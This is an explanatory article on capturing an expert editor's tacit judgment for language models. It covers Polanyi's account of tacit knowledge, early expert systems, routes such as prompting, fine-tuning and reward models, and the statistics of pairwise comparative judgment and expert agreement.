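# Turning an expert's unspoken judgment into guidance for AI models: comparisons, reasons and examples

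## Why experts can judge work they cannot explain

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person can use but cannot fully put into words. Doctors, editors, teachers and engineers all rely on it, which makes their judgment hard to hand over to someone else. Lately, people often try to hand it over to a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. The model can draft an article or mark an essay, but it works to a fairly generic standard unless someone supplies a better one, and the person who has that better standard often can't write it down. Elicitation is any procedure that records an expert's judgment.

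Every's *The Case for Cloning Your Coworkers* (2026) describes the company's attempt to automate the editorial judgment of its editor in chief, Kate Lee. Every has about thirty people, publishes a technology newsletter and builds software. Its chief executive, Dan Shipper, had wanted to do this for years and had more than 30,000 of Lee's past edits. Every says that models were not good enough to use them until GPT-5.6 came out, and that at least one of its writers now runs articles through a tool named KateBench before filing. Platformer, a newsletter whose author interviewed Shipper, adds that the company built a copy-editing agent from the edits and tested it against Lee's earlier work. Shipper wanted to use the edits in addition to Every's written rules; the company reports elsewhere that Lee has put its house style guide into a shared project on Claude, Anthropic's model.

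Some editors readily admit that they can explain little of their judgment. Squires, a scholar of publishing, interviewed British commissioning editors, who decide which books a publisher buys, and they described the decision as gut instinct. One called it "a kind of emotional feeling". Suppose an editor like that picks the second of two drafts because it "moves", and a week later picks the slower of two others because it "has room to breathe". Both picks may be excellent, but the two reasons would give a writer contradictory instructions.

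### Polanyi's idea, and two things people confuse with it

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, summed this up in *The Tacit Dimension*: "we can know more than we can tell". The blog essay *Tacit knowledge* (2020) points out that this defines tacit knowledge only negatively, as knowledge that can't be told. The definition therefore depends heavily on what counts as telling.

In *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, Polanyi (1966) proposes a mechanism for this. When we recognise a face, we attend to the whole face while relying on many details we are not attending to. He calls our awareness of the details subsidiary and our awareness of the face focal. Some details are subliminal, such as the contractions of the eye muscles that help an object look steady, which nobody can feel. Others are marginal, at the edge of vision, where we could look at them directly if we chose. In both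 cases the expert attends to the result. Medical students spend weeks learning to see true shapes in an X-ray of a lung, and Polanyi argues that their success does not show that the teacher managed to tell them how. Each student had to discover what the shapes look like, and can't put it into words either.

His bicycle example is the one to keep in mind, because a perfectly good sentence exists in that case. To stay upright, a cyclist who tips by an angle *a* at speed *v* must steer toward the side of the fall along a curve whose radius *r* obeys r ∝ v²/a. That is true, and no use at all to someone wobbling down a path. Polanyi adds that a cyclist may have an entirely wrong idea of how balancing works and go on cycling happily. So "cannot be told" need not mean that no true description exists. It can mean that the person who has the skill does not have the description, or that the description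 does nothing for the person who hears it. (A machine might be able to use the formula where a child can't, which is one reason to be careful about calling any knowledge permanently tacit.)

Polanyi concludes that all explicit knowledge in turn rests on tacit knowledge. Someone who has memorised a driving manual without ever seeing a car still has to work out which objects the words refer to, and then practise until they no longer think about the text. Similarly, a writer can follow the advice "Cut the throat-clearing" only if they can already recognise throat-clearing.

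Much of what passes for tacit knowledge is knowledge that nobody has written down yet. A writer who built an AI editor for Every by choosing examples and spelling out values and rules was surprised by how clearly her own judgment "came into focus" in the process. That knowledge could be put into words, but no one had needed to do so because colleagues picked it up by working alongside each other. Polanyi's marginal clues roughly match this kind of knowledge, and his subliminal clues roughly match the kind that an expert can't explain however long the interview runs. It is hard to tell from outside which kind an expert has until someone has made a serious attempt to write it down.

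Tacit knowledge and plain preference look identical in a record of decisions. An editor who strikes out every exclamation mark may know something about readers, or may just dislike exclamation marks. Polanyi's account separates the two in principle, because tacit knowing in his sense includes a claim about something real, which may later show itself in ways nobody foresaw. Unlike a dislike of exclamation marks, such a claim can be wrong. If an editor senses that readers will give up on a chapter halfway through, they can prove her wrong by finishing it.

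Experts' actual verdicts mix knowledge and taste with other influences. Squires found that when editors choose books, taste and gut instinct combine with company behaviour and the state of the market. In a conversation with Lee that Every published, Shipper recalled assuming that experience at a big newspaper would carry over to his company, then finding out how different editors are from one another. Some of that difference is presumably knowledge of a particular readership and some is taste, but we can't tell from his story how much is each. The distinction may not matter much to a company that just wants drafts its editor will approve, since it wants her preferences as well, but it matters a good deal when someone presents the resulting guidance as a general standard of good writing.

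### The knowledge-acquisition bottleneck

Computer scientists ran into this problem half a century ago. An expert system is a program that imitates a specialist's decisions by applying stored rules. *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (Feigenbaum, 1977) describes one called PUFF, which Feigenbaum's group at Stanford built to diagnose lung disease from breathing tests. Engineers worked through one hundred cases with a lung physiologist, chosen to span the range of disease, and produced 55 rules. One rule applies when a patient has at least mild obstruction of the airways, at least a mild defect in how gas passes from the lungs into the blood, and two measures of lung volume above set thresholds. The program then records strongly suggestive evidence, with a weight of 0.9, that the obstruction is emphysema.

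No medical textbook contained these rules. Feigenbaum explained that the specialist "knows more than he is aware of knowing" and keeps the knowledge private because he is unable, not unwilling, to share it. But Feigenbaum was more hopeful than Polanyi. He thought a patient second party could uncover the knowledge by taking the expert through many very specific problems. With PUFF, the engineers wrote down each rule as it emerged and ran more cases through the program. The physiologist was sometimes surprised and sometimes frustrated by the wrong diagnoses that followed logically from what he had told them, and they then fixed the rules. The process took less than fifty hours of his time.

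PUFF reused the reasoning machinery of MYCIN, an earlier program for diagnosing infections, with the infection rules removed. The knowledge could not be reused, so each new field meant starting again with a new expert. This is why people spoke of a bottleneck, even though fifty hours may not sound like much. Feigenbaum called the acquisition of such knowledge "the bottleneck problem", and *The Stanford Heuristic Programming Project* (1980) argues that if a system's power depends mainly on how good and how complete its knowledge is, then getting that knowledge limits everything else.

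Not everyone who built expert systems found it so hard to elicit an expert's knowledge. D'Agapeyeff, writing from a company that built these systems commercially, suggested in *The nature of expertise and its elicitation for business expert systems* that elicitation may be relatively simple, rather difficult or virtually impossible, depending on the expert and the expertise. That seems right, and it is a reason not to treat all expertise as a mystery.

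The word "bottleneck" also covered two separate difficulties. Experts could not say what they knew, and the program could accept only rules in a fixed form. *Modeling Expertise*, a chapter from the National Academies, points out that even if someone could draw out everything an expert knows, they would still have to find a way to represent it, and that rules may be poorly suited to perceptual knowledge or knowledge of people and customs. PUFF, for example, would have had no way to represent an editor's sense that a paragraph condescends to the reader.

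Language models mostly remove the need to put an expert's judgment into formal rules. *BC Protocol* (Zou and Xu, 2026) contrasts the IF-THEN rules that the older methods were designed to produce with the ordinary-language reasoning that developers can now use to train models. MYCIN could not have used an instruction like "be encouraging, but don't give away the answer", but a language model can. Language models only partly remove the other difficulty, which is that experts struggle to put their judgment into words. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model can skip the expert's self-description, infer a way of deciding from examples of the expert's behaviour, and write it out in prose for other people. Meta-DENDRAL, an earlier program from Feigenbaum's group, also inferred rules from examples. It used measurements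 on known molecules to work out how molecules break apart, but it needed its data in a notation that the group had designed for the purpose, whereas Lee's edits are ordinary edited articles.

PUFF applied each rule exactly as written, every time, and the physiologist could find a faulty rule and change it. Some of that is lost with loosely written prose, because a model follows it only approximately.

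### How an expert's material reaches a model

A language model's output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, and on its prompt, the text it receives when someone uses it. An expert's judgment can influence the output through either.

Putting guidance in the prompt is the simpler route. The prompt can hold instructions, such as a principle (a one-sentence description, in ordinary language, of what makes an output better) or a rubric (a list of criteria, sometimes weighted, for scoring an output). It can also hold exemplars, which are pieces of the expert's own work for the model to follow. Putting a handful of exemplars in the prompt is called few-shot prompting. Prompting doesn't change the model's weights, so the material has to be included each time, and space is limited. But the expert can read everything the model has been given and change it quickly. Katie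 Parrott, a staff writer at Every, built her own style guide by showing Claude pieces she had written and letting it question her about what she likes. She still swaps stale examples for fresh ones, according to a colleague's account in Every.

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights. A developer collects examples, such as a few hundred raw drafts, each paired with the version the editor sent back, and continues the model's training on them. Each training step adjusts the weights to make the editor's version a slightly more probable continuation of the draft. Afterwards, the prompt doesn't need to include the editor's preferences, but they are stored in the weights, where no one can read them. If she changes her mind, about semicolons for example, someone has to train the model again.

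A reward model, by contrast, only scores text, giving each piece a number. Developers train it on human judgments, typically pairs of texts in which a person preferred one to the other, and adjust it until the preferred text tends to score higher. They can then use the scores to pick the best of several drafts or to train another model to write text that scores well. The second use is the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of shaping commercial chatbots.

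People can also get verdicts without training a model, by using an LLM judge. This is an ordinary language model prompted to evaluate work, perhaps with a rubric or some past verdicts attached, and it can give its assessment in words. The Substack writer @jasmine set one up without code. Claude had been telling the writer to remove language that read as "too casual", but once it had the writer's past work and stated goals, it treated the slang as part of the writer's voice. Platformer made a similar bot using its own editing logs and found that it had picked up the newsletter's usual concerns, such as a punchier opening and fair treatment of sources.

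### Choices, reasons and finished work

All of these routes need material from the expert, and few experts have left 30,000 edits. Tens to a few thousand judgments is more usual, so it matters what each judgment contains. An expert can make choices, give reasons, or hand over finished work. Hoffman and Shadbolt's *Eliciting knowledge from experts* sorts the older techniques in much the same way, into analysis of the expert's usual tasks, interviews, and contrived tasks that reveal reasoning without necessarily asking about it.

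A pairwise comparison, or A/B comparison, is a contrived task of this sort, in which the expert sees two drafts and says which is better. It asks experts to do only what they are good at, but each answer carries at most one bit of information because there are only two possibilities. Suppose thirty features of a draft might each matter or not matter to an editor. That makes 2³⁰ combinations, about a billion. The best possible question rules out half of them, so finding the right combination takes at least thirty comparisons, even with ideal questions and perfectly consistent answers. Real pairs are far from ideal, because the better draft is usually shorter, clearer and better sourced all at once. Zou and Xu complain that a ranking of A over B doesn't include the reason for it. The ranking also doesn't show whether A was any good, or whether both drafts lacked something the editor would have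 added. Statistical models can turn many such choices into scores, but they can't recover information that the comparisons never collected.

Reasons convey far more information per minute, when experts can give them. *Modeling Expertise* has an example of what they leave out. Alan Schoenfeld, teaching students to solve mathematical problems, thought aloud as he worked through simpler versions of a hard one. He got a pair of roots and dropped them, saying, "I don't really see anything that I can push or that'll generalize." Students could hear his strategy of trying easy cases and looking for a pattern, but not how he knew that these particular roots led nowhere. Zou and Xu similarly complain that experts who write out their reasoning alone tend to skip the steps that have become obvious to them. A stated reason can also be sincere but mistaken, like the cyclist's theory of balance, and psychologists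 have documented such mistakes well beyond cycling.

Finished work shows an expert's judgment applied to real problems, without the expert performing for an interviewer, but many different rules could have produced the same work. The same chapter describes a hypothetical trainee who watches an expert deal with a panel showing three warning signs. The expert checks the power supply, swaps a board and resets a gauge. Each sign may have required its own action. Or the three actions may have been a response to the combination of signs, and a different third sign would have required an entirely different response. The expert may also have recognised a familiar fault and applied the usual fix. All three explanations fit what the trainee saw, but they imply different ways to handle the next panel.

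An edit records a choice more clearly than most finished work does, because it preserves both the rejected version and the accepted one. The sentences an editor left alone are harder to interpret. She may have thought they were good, decided they weren't worth a fight with the writer, or run out of time before a deadline.

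## Running an A/B comparison interview

Interpreting an expert's old edits takes a lot of guesswork. An interviewer can avoid some of it by asking the expert to choose between pairs of drafts. Psychologists have studied this procedure for about a century. Exam researchers adopted it in the 1990s, calling it comparative judgment, and most of the evidence on how to run it comes from them. They usually work with panels of examiners, so some of their findings do not apply to a single editor.

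### Setting up the interview

The interviewer starts by collecting drafts that range from poor to excellent. Jones and Davies (2023) explain in their how-to guide, *Comparative judgement in education research*, that choices get easier as the items differ more. If every draft is competent, the expert will spend hours on near-ties, and nobody will learn which faults she would reject on sight. Some of the drafts should come from the language model that the guidance is for, since its faults may differ from a junior writer's.

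It helps to include a few drafts whose quality is already clear. In *Rank ordering versus marking*, a study for the English exams regulator Ofqual, Holmes, Black and Morin gave examiners "anchor" essays spread across the range of quality. They recommend that each anchor be about equally good in every respect. An essay with a brilliant argument and hopeless structure makes a bad anchor because examiners will disagree about where it ranks.

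Comparing every possible pair of drafts can take too long, so the interviewer may have to choose which pairs to use. With *n* drafts there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 20 drafts make 190. In the data Benton and Gallacher analysed in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, judges needed about three and a half minutes to compare two 500-word essays. At that pace, 190 pairs take about eleven hours.

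The interviewer doesn't have to ask about all 190 pairs. Twenty drafts can be put in 20! different orders, about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, and each answer can at best rule out half of them. Even an expert who never makes a mistake therefore has to answer at least 62 questions to settle the order. A simple method takes at most 69, or about four hours. The expert compares each new draft with the middle one of those already in order, then with the middle one of the half where it belongs, and so on until it has a place. But this method relies on every answer being right, and one mistake can put a draft in the wrong half.

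A more forgiving approach is to draw pairs at random, giving every draft the same number of comparisons, and use a statistical model to average out the mistakes. Jones and Davies pass on a common guideline of ten comparisons for each item. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, reanalysed 101 datasets and found that this is generally enough. The guideline is not much help with a pool of 20 drafts, because it comes to 200 comparisons, which is more than the number of pairs. For five items or fewer, Jones and Davies suggest asking for a ranking instead. Ranking may also suit larger sets. In the Ofqual study, examiners who ranked 60 history essays with the help of anchors took about as long as examiners who marked them, while the full set of paired comparisons took much longer. If an editor has ten short drafts that fit on a table, ranking them is probably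 the better choice.

The interviewer has to settle on one question and keep to it, because the same editor may answer "Which is the better writing?" and "Which would you publish?" differently. Walland and Benton (2026), in *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking*, told their judges to read both essays and decide without re-marking them, and said that a gut reaction was fine and needed no justification. That instruction suits tacit knowledge well, because an expert who expects to defend each choice may start picking the option she can defend instead of the one she thinks is better.

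The interviewer removes names, dates and any sign of whether a person or a model wrote the draft, because such details can influence even conscientious judges. Benton and Gallacher quote an earlier study of filmed speaking tests, which found that the candidates' looks, personalities and nationalities influenced the judges to some extent.

The interviewer also shuffles the sequence of pairs and decides at random which draft comes first. This matters more for long texts. *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement* (Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs, 2022) relays the assessment researcher Tom Bramley's worry that nobody can take in two essays at once. Features of the first may colour the reading of the second, and the judge may end up measuring both against a standard in her head, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary. Random order doesn't prevent these effects, but it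 keeps them from favouring particular drafts. It also helps the interviewer detect them, since an expert who picks the first draft in 70 of 100 shuffled pairs is responding partly to position.

Whether to allow ties is less clear. Forcing a choice loses little, because two equally good drafts will each win about half the time and end up with similar scores, whereas a "no difference" button lets a tired expert avoid deciding. But Routh, Paramasivam and colleagues (2023) point out in *Rating and ranking preparedness characteristics important for veterinary workplace clinical training* that choosing between very similar things is hard work. A reasonable compromise is to require a choice and then ask whether it was clear or close. This takes a second and separates firm preferences from guesses. However, the answer is itself a rating, so what counts as "close" may shift over a long afternoon.

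The interviewer should show the expert some pairs again on another day, with the order reversed. If she makes the same choice in 16 of 20 repeats, she agrees with herself 80% of the time, although with so few repeats the true rate could plausibly be from about 58% to 92%. This figure also understates her consistency. An expert who picks her preferred draft 90% of the time will agree with herself on only 82% of repeats (0.9² + 0.1²), because picking the other draft on only one of the two occasions produces a mismatch.

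Finally, the interviewer needs a stopping rule, preferably set in advance. It can be a number of questions, or a condition such as twenty answers in a row that leave the top five drafts unchanged. Spreading the questions over several days limits fatigue.

### Turning choices into scores

A list of choices becomes more useful once each draft has a score. Louis Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) shows how to get scores from the inconsistency in people's choices. Someone who compares the same two handwriting samples on different days will not always pick the same one. Thurstone supposed that the impression each sample makes varies around a usual value, and that the judge picks whichever sample makes the stronger impression that day. The closer the two usual values are, the more often her choice will change, so the proportion of times she picks A over B indicates how far apart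 they are.

His law of comparative judgment is

S_A − S_B = x · √(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2rσ_Aσ_B)

S_A and S_B are the scale values. Each σ measures how much the impression of that item varies, so an ambiguous item has a large σ. x is the proportion of choices for A, converted into standard deviations of a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The correlation r accounts for anything that affects both impressions at once. A judge in a generous mood thinks better of both samples, which makes r positive, while a very fine sample can make its neighbour look worse, which makes r negative.

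A few dozen answers aren't enough to estimate all of these quantities. The simplest version, which Thurstone called Case V, assumes that all items vary equally and that r is zero, so the gap is 1.41x in units of σ. He recommended this version only for "rather coarse scaling". Kelly and colleagues note that modern comparative judgment is based on it.

Thurstone stated the law for one person who judges every pair many times. Thurstone's *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences* gives several hundred judgments of each pair as the ideal. A senior editor won't read the same two drafts that many times, so in practice researchers ask about each pair once or not at all, and use a model to combine evidence from different pairs.

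The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each draft one score and sets

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

where *a* and *b* are the scores of A and B. Suppose three drafts have scores of 2, 1 and 0. The first has a one-point lead over the second, so its chance of winning is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. It leads the third by two points, and wins about 88% of the time. Only gaps matter, so adding ten to every score changes nothing. The odds of winning multiply along the scale: one point means odds of about 2.7 to 1, and two points mean 2.7 × 2.7, or 7.4 to 1. This is how the model can predict the result for a pair that the expert has never seen.

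To fit the model, a program starts with rough scores and adjusts them until each draft's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. This fails when a draft has won every comparison. Any finite score predicts at least a small chance of defeat, so a higher score always fits better and the estimate increases without limit. Hamilton and Tawn (2024), in *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement*, note that this happens often, because most exercises have many items and few judgments. The standard fix moves each draft's win count slightly toward half its number of comparisons. With the usual setting, a draft that has won ten out of ten counts as having won 9.7. If it met the same opponent all ten times, the gap between their scores is about 3.5 points instead of infinite.

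An editor may not need a statistical model and could instead count each draft's wins in a spreadsheet. Jones (2025), in *Comparative judgement without the fancy statistics*, reanalysed published studies using raw scores in place of the fitted model, and the results became less reliable and less valid in only about a fifth of cases. Counting wins should work well enough when every draft has been compared with drafts of similar strength. The model matters more when some drafts have been compared mostly with strong ones, and it is also the basis for training software to score new work.

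### Spending questions on close pairs

The interviewer learns little from asking an expert to compare two drafts when one is plainly better, because the answer is predictable. In the Bradley–Terry model, the information from one comparison is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance that the first draft wins. An evenly matched pair gives 0.25. In an example from Jones and Davies, one student's essay would beat another's 91% of the time, so comparing them gives about 0.08, a third as much.

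The standard error of a draft's score is one over the square root of the sum of these amounts across all its comparisons. Twenty evenly matched comparisons add up to 5, which gives a standard error of about 0.45. At that level of error, two drafts whose scores differ by a full point still cannot be reliably told apart.

Adaptive selection uses the answers so far to pick closely matched pairs. The simplest form is the Swiss system from chess tournaments, where players with the same number of wins play each other. Adaptive selection needs fewer questions for the same precision, and for a while its results also seemed extremely reliable.

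Researchers in this field usually measure reliability as the share of the variance in scores that is not estimation error. If the scores have a standard deviation of 2 and a typical standard error of 1, reliability is (4 − 1)/4, or 0.75. Kelly and colleagues cite an overview of 16 exercises with reliabilities from 0.73 to 0.99, higher than markers usually achieve on essays. Whitehouse and Pollitt, in *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order*, paired geography essays adaptively and obtained very high reliability. Yet Holmes and colleagues report that the resulting scores correlated at only 0.63 with ordinary marks, though they add that this is not much below the usual agreement between two essay markers.

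Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, showed by simulation that adaptive pairing can substantially inflate the reliability figure, with values above 0.8 from random data. For example, if a judge flips a coin to decide every match in a Swiss tournament of 16 essays, one essay will have won all four of its matches after four rounds. Its last win was over an essay that had itself won three times, so the model gives it credit for beating a strong opponent. The same thing happens in reverse at the bottom. These chance results spread the scores further apart at both ends of the scale, and the reliability formula counts the extra spread as real variation in quality.

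Real essays show the same effect. In the data that Benton and Gallacher used, adaptive pairing had a reported reliability of 0.97 and random pairing only 0.72, but the scores from random pairing better predicted the same pupils' other English results. After findings like these, according to Hamilton and Tawn, one commercial platform made its pairing less adaptive, and the largest one, No More Marking, stopped looking into an adaptive scheme. Hamilton and Tawn regret this because they think adaptive pairing does reduce the number of comparisons needed, and that the problem is in how the scores are estimated. They propose bootstrapping, in which a program simulates new data, measures how far off the estimates are and corrects for it. In their simulations, this removed most of the bias.

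An editor's assistant with one expert, a few dozen drafts and a free afternoon probably doesn't need adaptive pairing. A first round of random pairs, followed by a second round that pairs drafts with similar scores, gets much of the benefit. To test the scores, the interviewer can leave some random pairs out of the fitting and check how many of the expert's choices on them the scores predict. Because those pairs are random, adaptive pairing can't inflate the result.

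### Cycles, and pairs that differ in one respect

Sometimes an expert prefers draft A to B, B to C, and C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. The Bradley–Terry model gives all three drafts the same score because each has won once and lost once, as if the expert had no preference.

Often a cycle is just noise. A judge who picks by coin flip will produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three drafts. Even an expert who follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly will produce one about 13% of the time when each draft is one point better than the next. So the interviewer should repeat the three comparisons before trying to interpret a cycle.

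If the cycle survives, the expert is probably weighing several things at once. Suppose she cares equally about argument, prose and sourcing, and picks whichever draft is better on at least two of them:

| Draft | Argument | Prose | Sourcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | best | middle | worst |
| B | middle | worst | best |
| C | worst | best | middle |

Suppose an expert compares drafts on argument, prose and sourcing, and prefers whichever draft is better on two of the three. A beats B on argument and prose, B beats C on argument and sourcing, and C beats A on prose and sourcing. Her preferences form a cycle even though she applied the same sensible rule each time. An interviewer who finds a cycle like this learns that a single score won't capture her judgment, and knows which three drafts to ask her about.

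Some methods can't reveal cycles at all. *The Tournament Tree Method for preference elicitation in Multi-criteria decision-making* (García-Zamora, Labella and Figueira, 2025) describes a method that needs only *m* − 1 comparisons for *m* options, so 19 for 20 drafts. Bare choices would require at least 62, and the method can use fewer only because each answer also conveys how strong the preference is. The paper presents the method's built-in consistency as an advantage. Asking no spare questions saves effort, but it also gives the expert no chance to contradict herself, and her contradictions may be some of the most useful information she can give.

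To find out how much a particular feature matters to the expert, the interviewer can take a single draft and change only that feature. For example, one version opens with an anecdote and the other with the main finding, while everything else is identical. If she consistently prefers one version, the opening must be the reason. Ordinary pairs differ in many ways at once, so her choice between them can't isolate the effect of one feature.

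One such pair is not enough, since the anecdote may have been a bad one. The interviewer should make the same change in perhaps ten drafts. If the expert prefers the direct opening in nine or ten of them, chance is an unlikely explanation, because random choices would favor it that often only about once in a hundred tries. A five-to-five split might mean that she doesn't care about openings, or that she likes anecdotes in profiles and dislikes them in news analysis. Sorting the drafts by type would help to tell which. Language models can quickly produce such variants, but someone has to check that the model changed only the opening.

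### Do people compare better than they rate?

Advocates of comparative judgment usually justify it by claiming that people are good at comparing and bad at rating. *Validity objections to comparative judgement* (Jones, 2024) gives the example that most of us can tell whether it is colder inside or outside, but not the temperature of the room.

Kelly and colleagues looked for the evidence in this literature and found surprisingly little. Researchers mostly cite Thurstone and the psychologist Donald Laming, but rarely examine what either showed. Thurstone worked with handwriting samples and short statements, which people can judge almost at a glance. Laming wrote that all judgments are comparisons, but he added that they are "little better than ordinal", and he spent much of his book on the many ways human judgment goes wrong. He thought comparing was better than rating, but he didn't think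 people did either well.

In reply, Jones points to an experiment in which secondary school pupils assessed each other's work. The average correlation between assessors was −0.02, meaning no agreement, when they gave absolute judgments, and 0.86 when they compared pairs. But these pupils were untrained and had no shared idea of what a seven out of ten looks like, as experienced examiners do.

Benton and Gallacher's test of the claim, on examiners, is the most direct one here. One group of examiners had compared 150 school essays in pairs, and 17 other examiners had each marked essays from the same set in the ordinary way. For each real comparison, Benton and Gallacher created an artificial one in which the winner was the essay that a given marker had scored higher. They then fitted the same kind of model to both sets of comparisons. The artificial comparisons predicted the pupils' other English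 results about as well as the real ones. The judges who compared essays had marked that exam paper before and the markers had not, so the test, if anything, favoured comparing.

They conclude that comparative judgment works because it collects many judgments of each essay and combines them statistically, and that putting two essays side by side adds nothing. The comparisons were also inefficient, taking about as much time per essay as marking it three times but predicting only about as well as marking it twice. Holmes and colleagues similarly found that marking, ranking and pairwise comparison put history essays in very similar orders.

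Comparisons cancel out differences between harsh and lenient examiners, but that advantage disappears when there is only one editor. They still help when her own standards drift. If she is in a generous mood on Tuesday, her ratings from that day will be too high, but in a comparison she will be generous to both drafts. Ratings also bunch together at the top of the scale, which is why Routh and colleagues asked about pairs when they wanted to know which of 91 characteristics matter most in veterinary students starting clinical training.

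So the general claim is too strong. Comparing is the safer choice for an expert who has never used a scale and doesn't trust one. An expert who has graded work for years may do just as well by rating, and much faster. Benton and Gallacher estimate that marking takes seven minutes per essay, so 20 essays would take under two and a half hours. This is easy to check with a particular expert, who can rate 20 drafts out of ten, compare some pairs of them a week later, and see how often the higher-rated draft wins.

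### What reliable scores leave open

An expert's comparisons can be highly reliable even if the expert is judging the wrong thing. Kelly and colleagues object to the claim, made by some advocates, that comparative judgments are more or less automatically valid because they pool the views of experts. They say that these researchers seldom define an expert, and that different groups can be equally reliable while wanting different things. In one study, pupils and teachers both compared reports of a chemistry experiment. Their reliabilities were similar (0.89 for pupils and 0.87 for teachers), but the pupils rewarded factual recall and the teachers rewarded scientific explanation.

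Jones and Inglis (2023), in *The validity of comparative judgement*, reply that they never took validity for granted and have spent years testing it. They found, for instance, that postgraduates who had given up mathematics at 16 judged mathematical work unreliably, and that the scores from their judgments matched those from mathematicians only modestly. This is good evidence that expertise affects the choices, though Jones concedes that advocates, himself included, have written the vast majority of this literature. With a single expert, there is no collective opinion to appeal to. Her reliability figure shows only that she agrees with herself, not whether other experts would agree with her.

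The choices also don't show how much better she thinks one draft is, because Bradley–Terry gaps measure how consistently she picks one draft over another. If two articles are identical except for a spelling mistake in one headline, she will pick the clean one every time, and the model will put a huge gap between them, although the mistake takes two seconds to fix. She might pick each of two very different essays half the time, giving them the same score, even if the choice between them matters a great deal to her.

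Comparisons also don't show whether either draft is any good, since the best of 20 bad drafts still comes first. Jones describes a study of school exams that used a fairly simple remedy. The researchers added scripts known to sit on the boundary between two grades and used the scores of those scripts as cut-offs. An editor could do the same with a few articles that she only just accepted. Drafts that score clearly below those articles are presumably not fit to publish, even if they beat many other drafts.

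The missing explanation has no such remedy. Kelly and colleagues doubt that a school-leaver who has lost a university place would be satisfied to hear that experts preferred other people's essays. A writer or language model told only that a draft scored 0.4 is in much the same position, because the score doesn't show what to change. The obvious next step is to ask the expert "why A?", which brings back all the difficulties of putting tacit knowledge into words.

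## How far experts agree, and whether agreement means they are right

It helps an interviewer to know how far to trust an editor's choice of draft A over draft B before asking her to explain it. She might choose B if she saw the same pair next month, and another editor might choose B today. Readers might also give up on A halfway through, even if editors prefer it. Each of these possibilities needs its own test, although people tend to discuss all three under the word "reliable".

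### The same expert, asked twice

Suppose an editor repeats 80% of her verdicts when she sees the pairs again. If she really does prefer one draft in every pair, and each time has the same small chance *e* of slipping and picking the other, we can find *e* by working backwards from the sum that turned 90% accuracy into 82% agreement:

(1 − e)² + e² = 0.8

which gives *e* ≈ 0.11. About 11% of her recorded verdicts therefore contradict her own preference. A model that knew her preferences perfectly would match only about 89% of the record, and anyone who demanded 95% would be asking it to predict her slips. For a repeat rate *r*, the same calculation puts the ceiling at (1 + √(2*r* − 1))/2.

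That 89% is a best case because it assumes her slips are spread evenly over the pairs. Suppose instead that she is certain about 60% of the pairs and chooses at random on the rest. She still repeats 80% of her verdicts (all of the 60% and half of the 40%), but nobody can predict the random ones better than chance, so the ceiling falls to 80%. Real editors presumably fall somewhere in between. If an editor mostly changes her mind on pairs she called close, her ceiling is probably nearer 80%.

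Actual repeat rates can be well below 80%. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ordinary ChatGPT users, not experts, compared pairs of answers to their own questions. Ten of them came back three days later and judged 75 pairs again. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 74% where they had first called one answer much better, and 59% where they had called it slightly better. The researchers then tested their reward model only on "much better" pairs, and it predicted 72.8% of the choices. That sounds mediocre, but a repeat rate of 74% puts the ceiling somewhere between 74% and 85%. (The repeat rate itself comes from only 46 verdicts, so all of this is rough.)

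If slips are the main problem, the interviewer can ask about each pair three times and take the majority answer. When slips are equally likely on every pair, this cuts an error rate of 11% to under 4%. It also triples the work, so it makes most sense for held-out judgments, which the interviewer uses to test the guidance.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) suggests checking first whether people give the same answer when asked again, since someone whose answer changes may never have had a preference to record. This is a sensible place to start, but it won't reveal a mistake that an expert makes every time, and an editor who remembers her first answer will look more reliable than she is.

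### Ten researchers and 135 proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, Anthropic, August 2026) examines how far experts agree when they judge AI safety research proposals, which often have no right answer to be checked against. The team began with 93 proposals that people had written for Anthropic's fellowship programme. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have prompted these proposals, and the team added some questions of its own. The model then wrote new proposals in response to the questions, and the team kept three for each of 45 questions, 135 in all.

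Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience judged the proposals, with four researchers on each question. Each first scored every proposal alone, from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (worthy of a full-time safety researcher), and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

People who have just persuaded each other will naturally agree, so Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other discussion pair, who had not heard the conversation. In *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), agreement among three annotators rose from 63% to about 85% after discussion, but this was agreement among the people who had held the discussion, and they were trying to reach a consensus.

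Working alone, the safety researchers agreed on 53% of pairs, barely better than tossing a coin. After discussion, and counting only judgments made with strong confidence, they agreed on 68%. The full results are less flattering to discussion:

| Confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
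| All | 53% | 49% |

Discussion did not raise agreement overall. It seems to have helped only with the judgments that researchers felt sure of, and the 68% is based on only about 60 comparisons. Discussion may have corrected some of those judgments or taught people which of their judgments deserved confidence, but these results can't distinguish between the two explanations. It did more than blend the partners' opinions, since averaging their original scores gave only 57%.

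The recorded conversations suggest which disagreements discussion can fix. Anthropic's model Fable 5 sorted 129 disagreements by their main cause. In 17%, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one of them didn't know about earlier work. A short conversation can clear up both. But 23% came from different expectations about the world, such as how widely a technique would work, and another 21% came from weighing importance, novelty and feasibility differently. In one case, a researcher liked a plan to check whether jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its rules) leave detectable traces, because it was a simple first step. The partner thought it was unoriginal, and both kept their rankings even though they understood each other.

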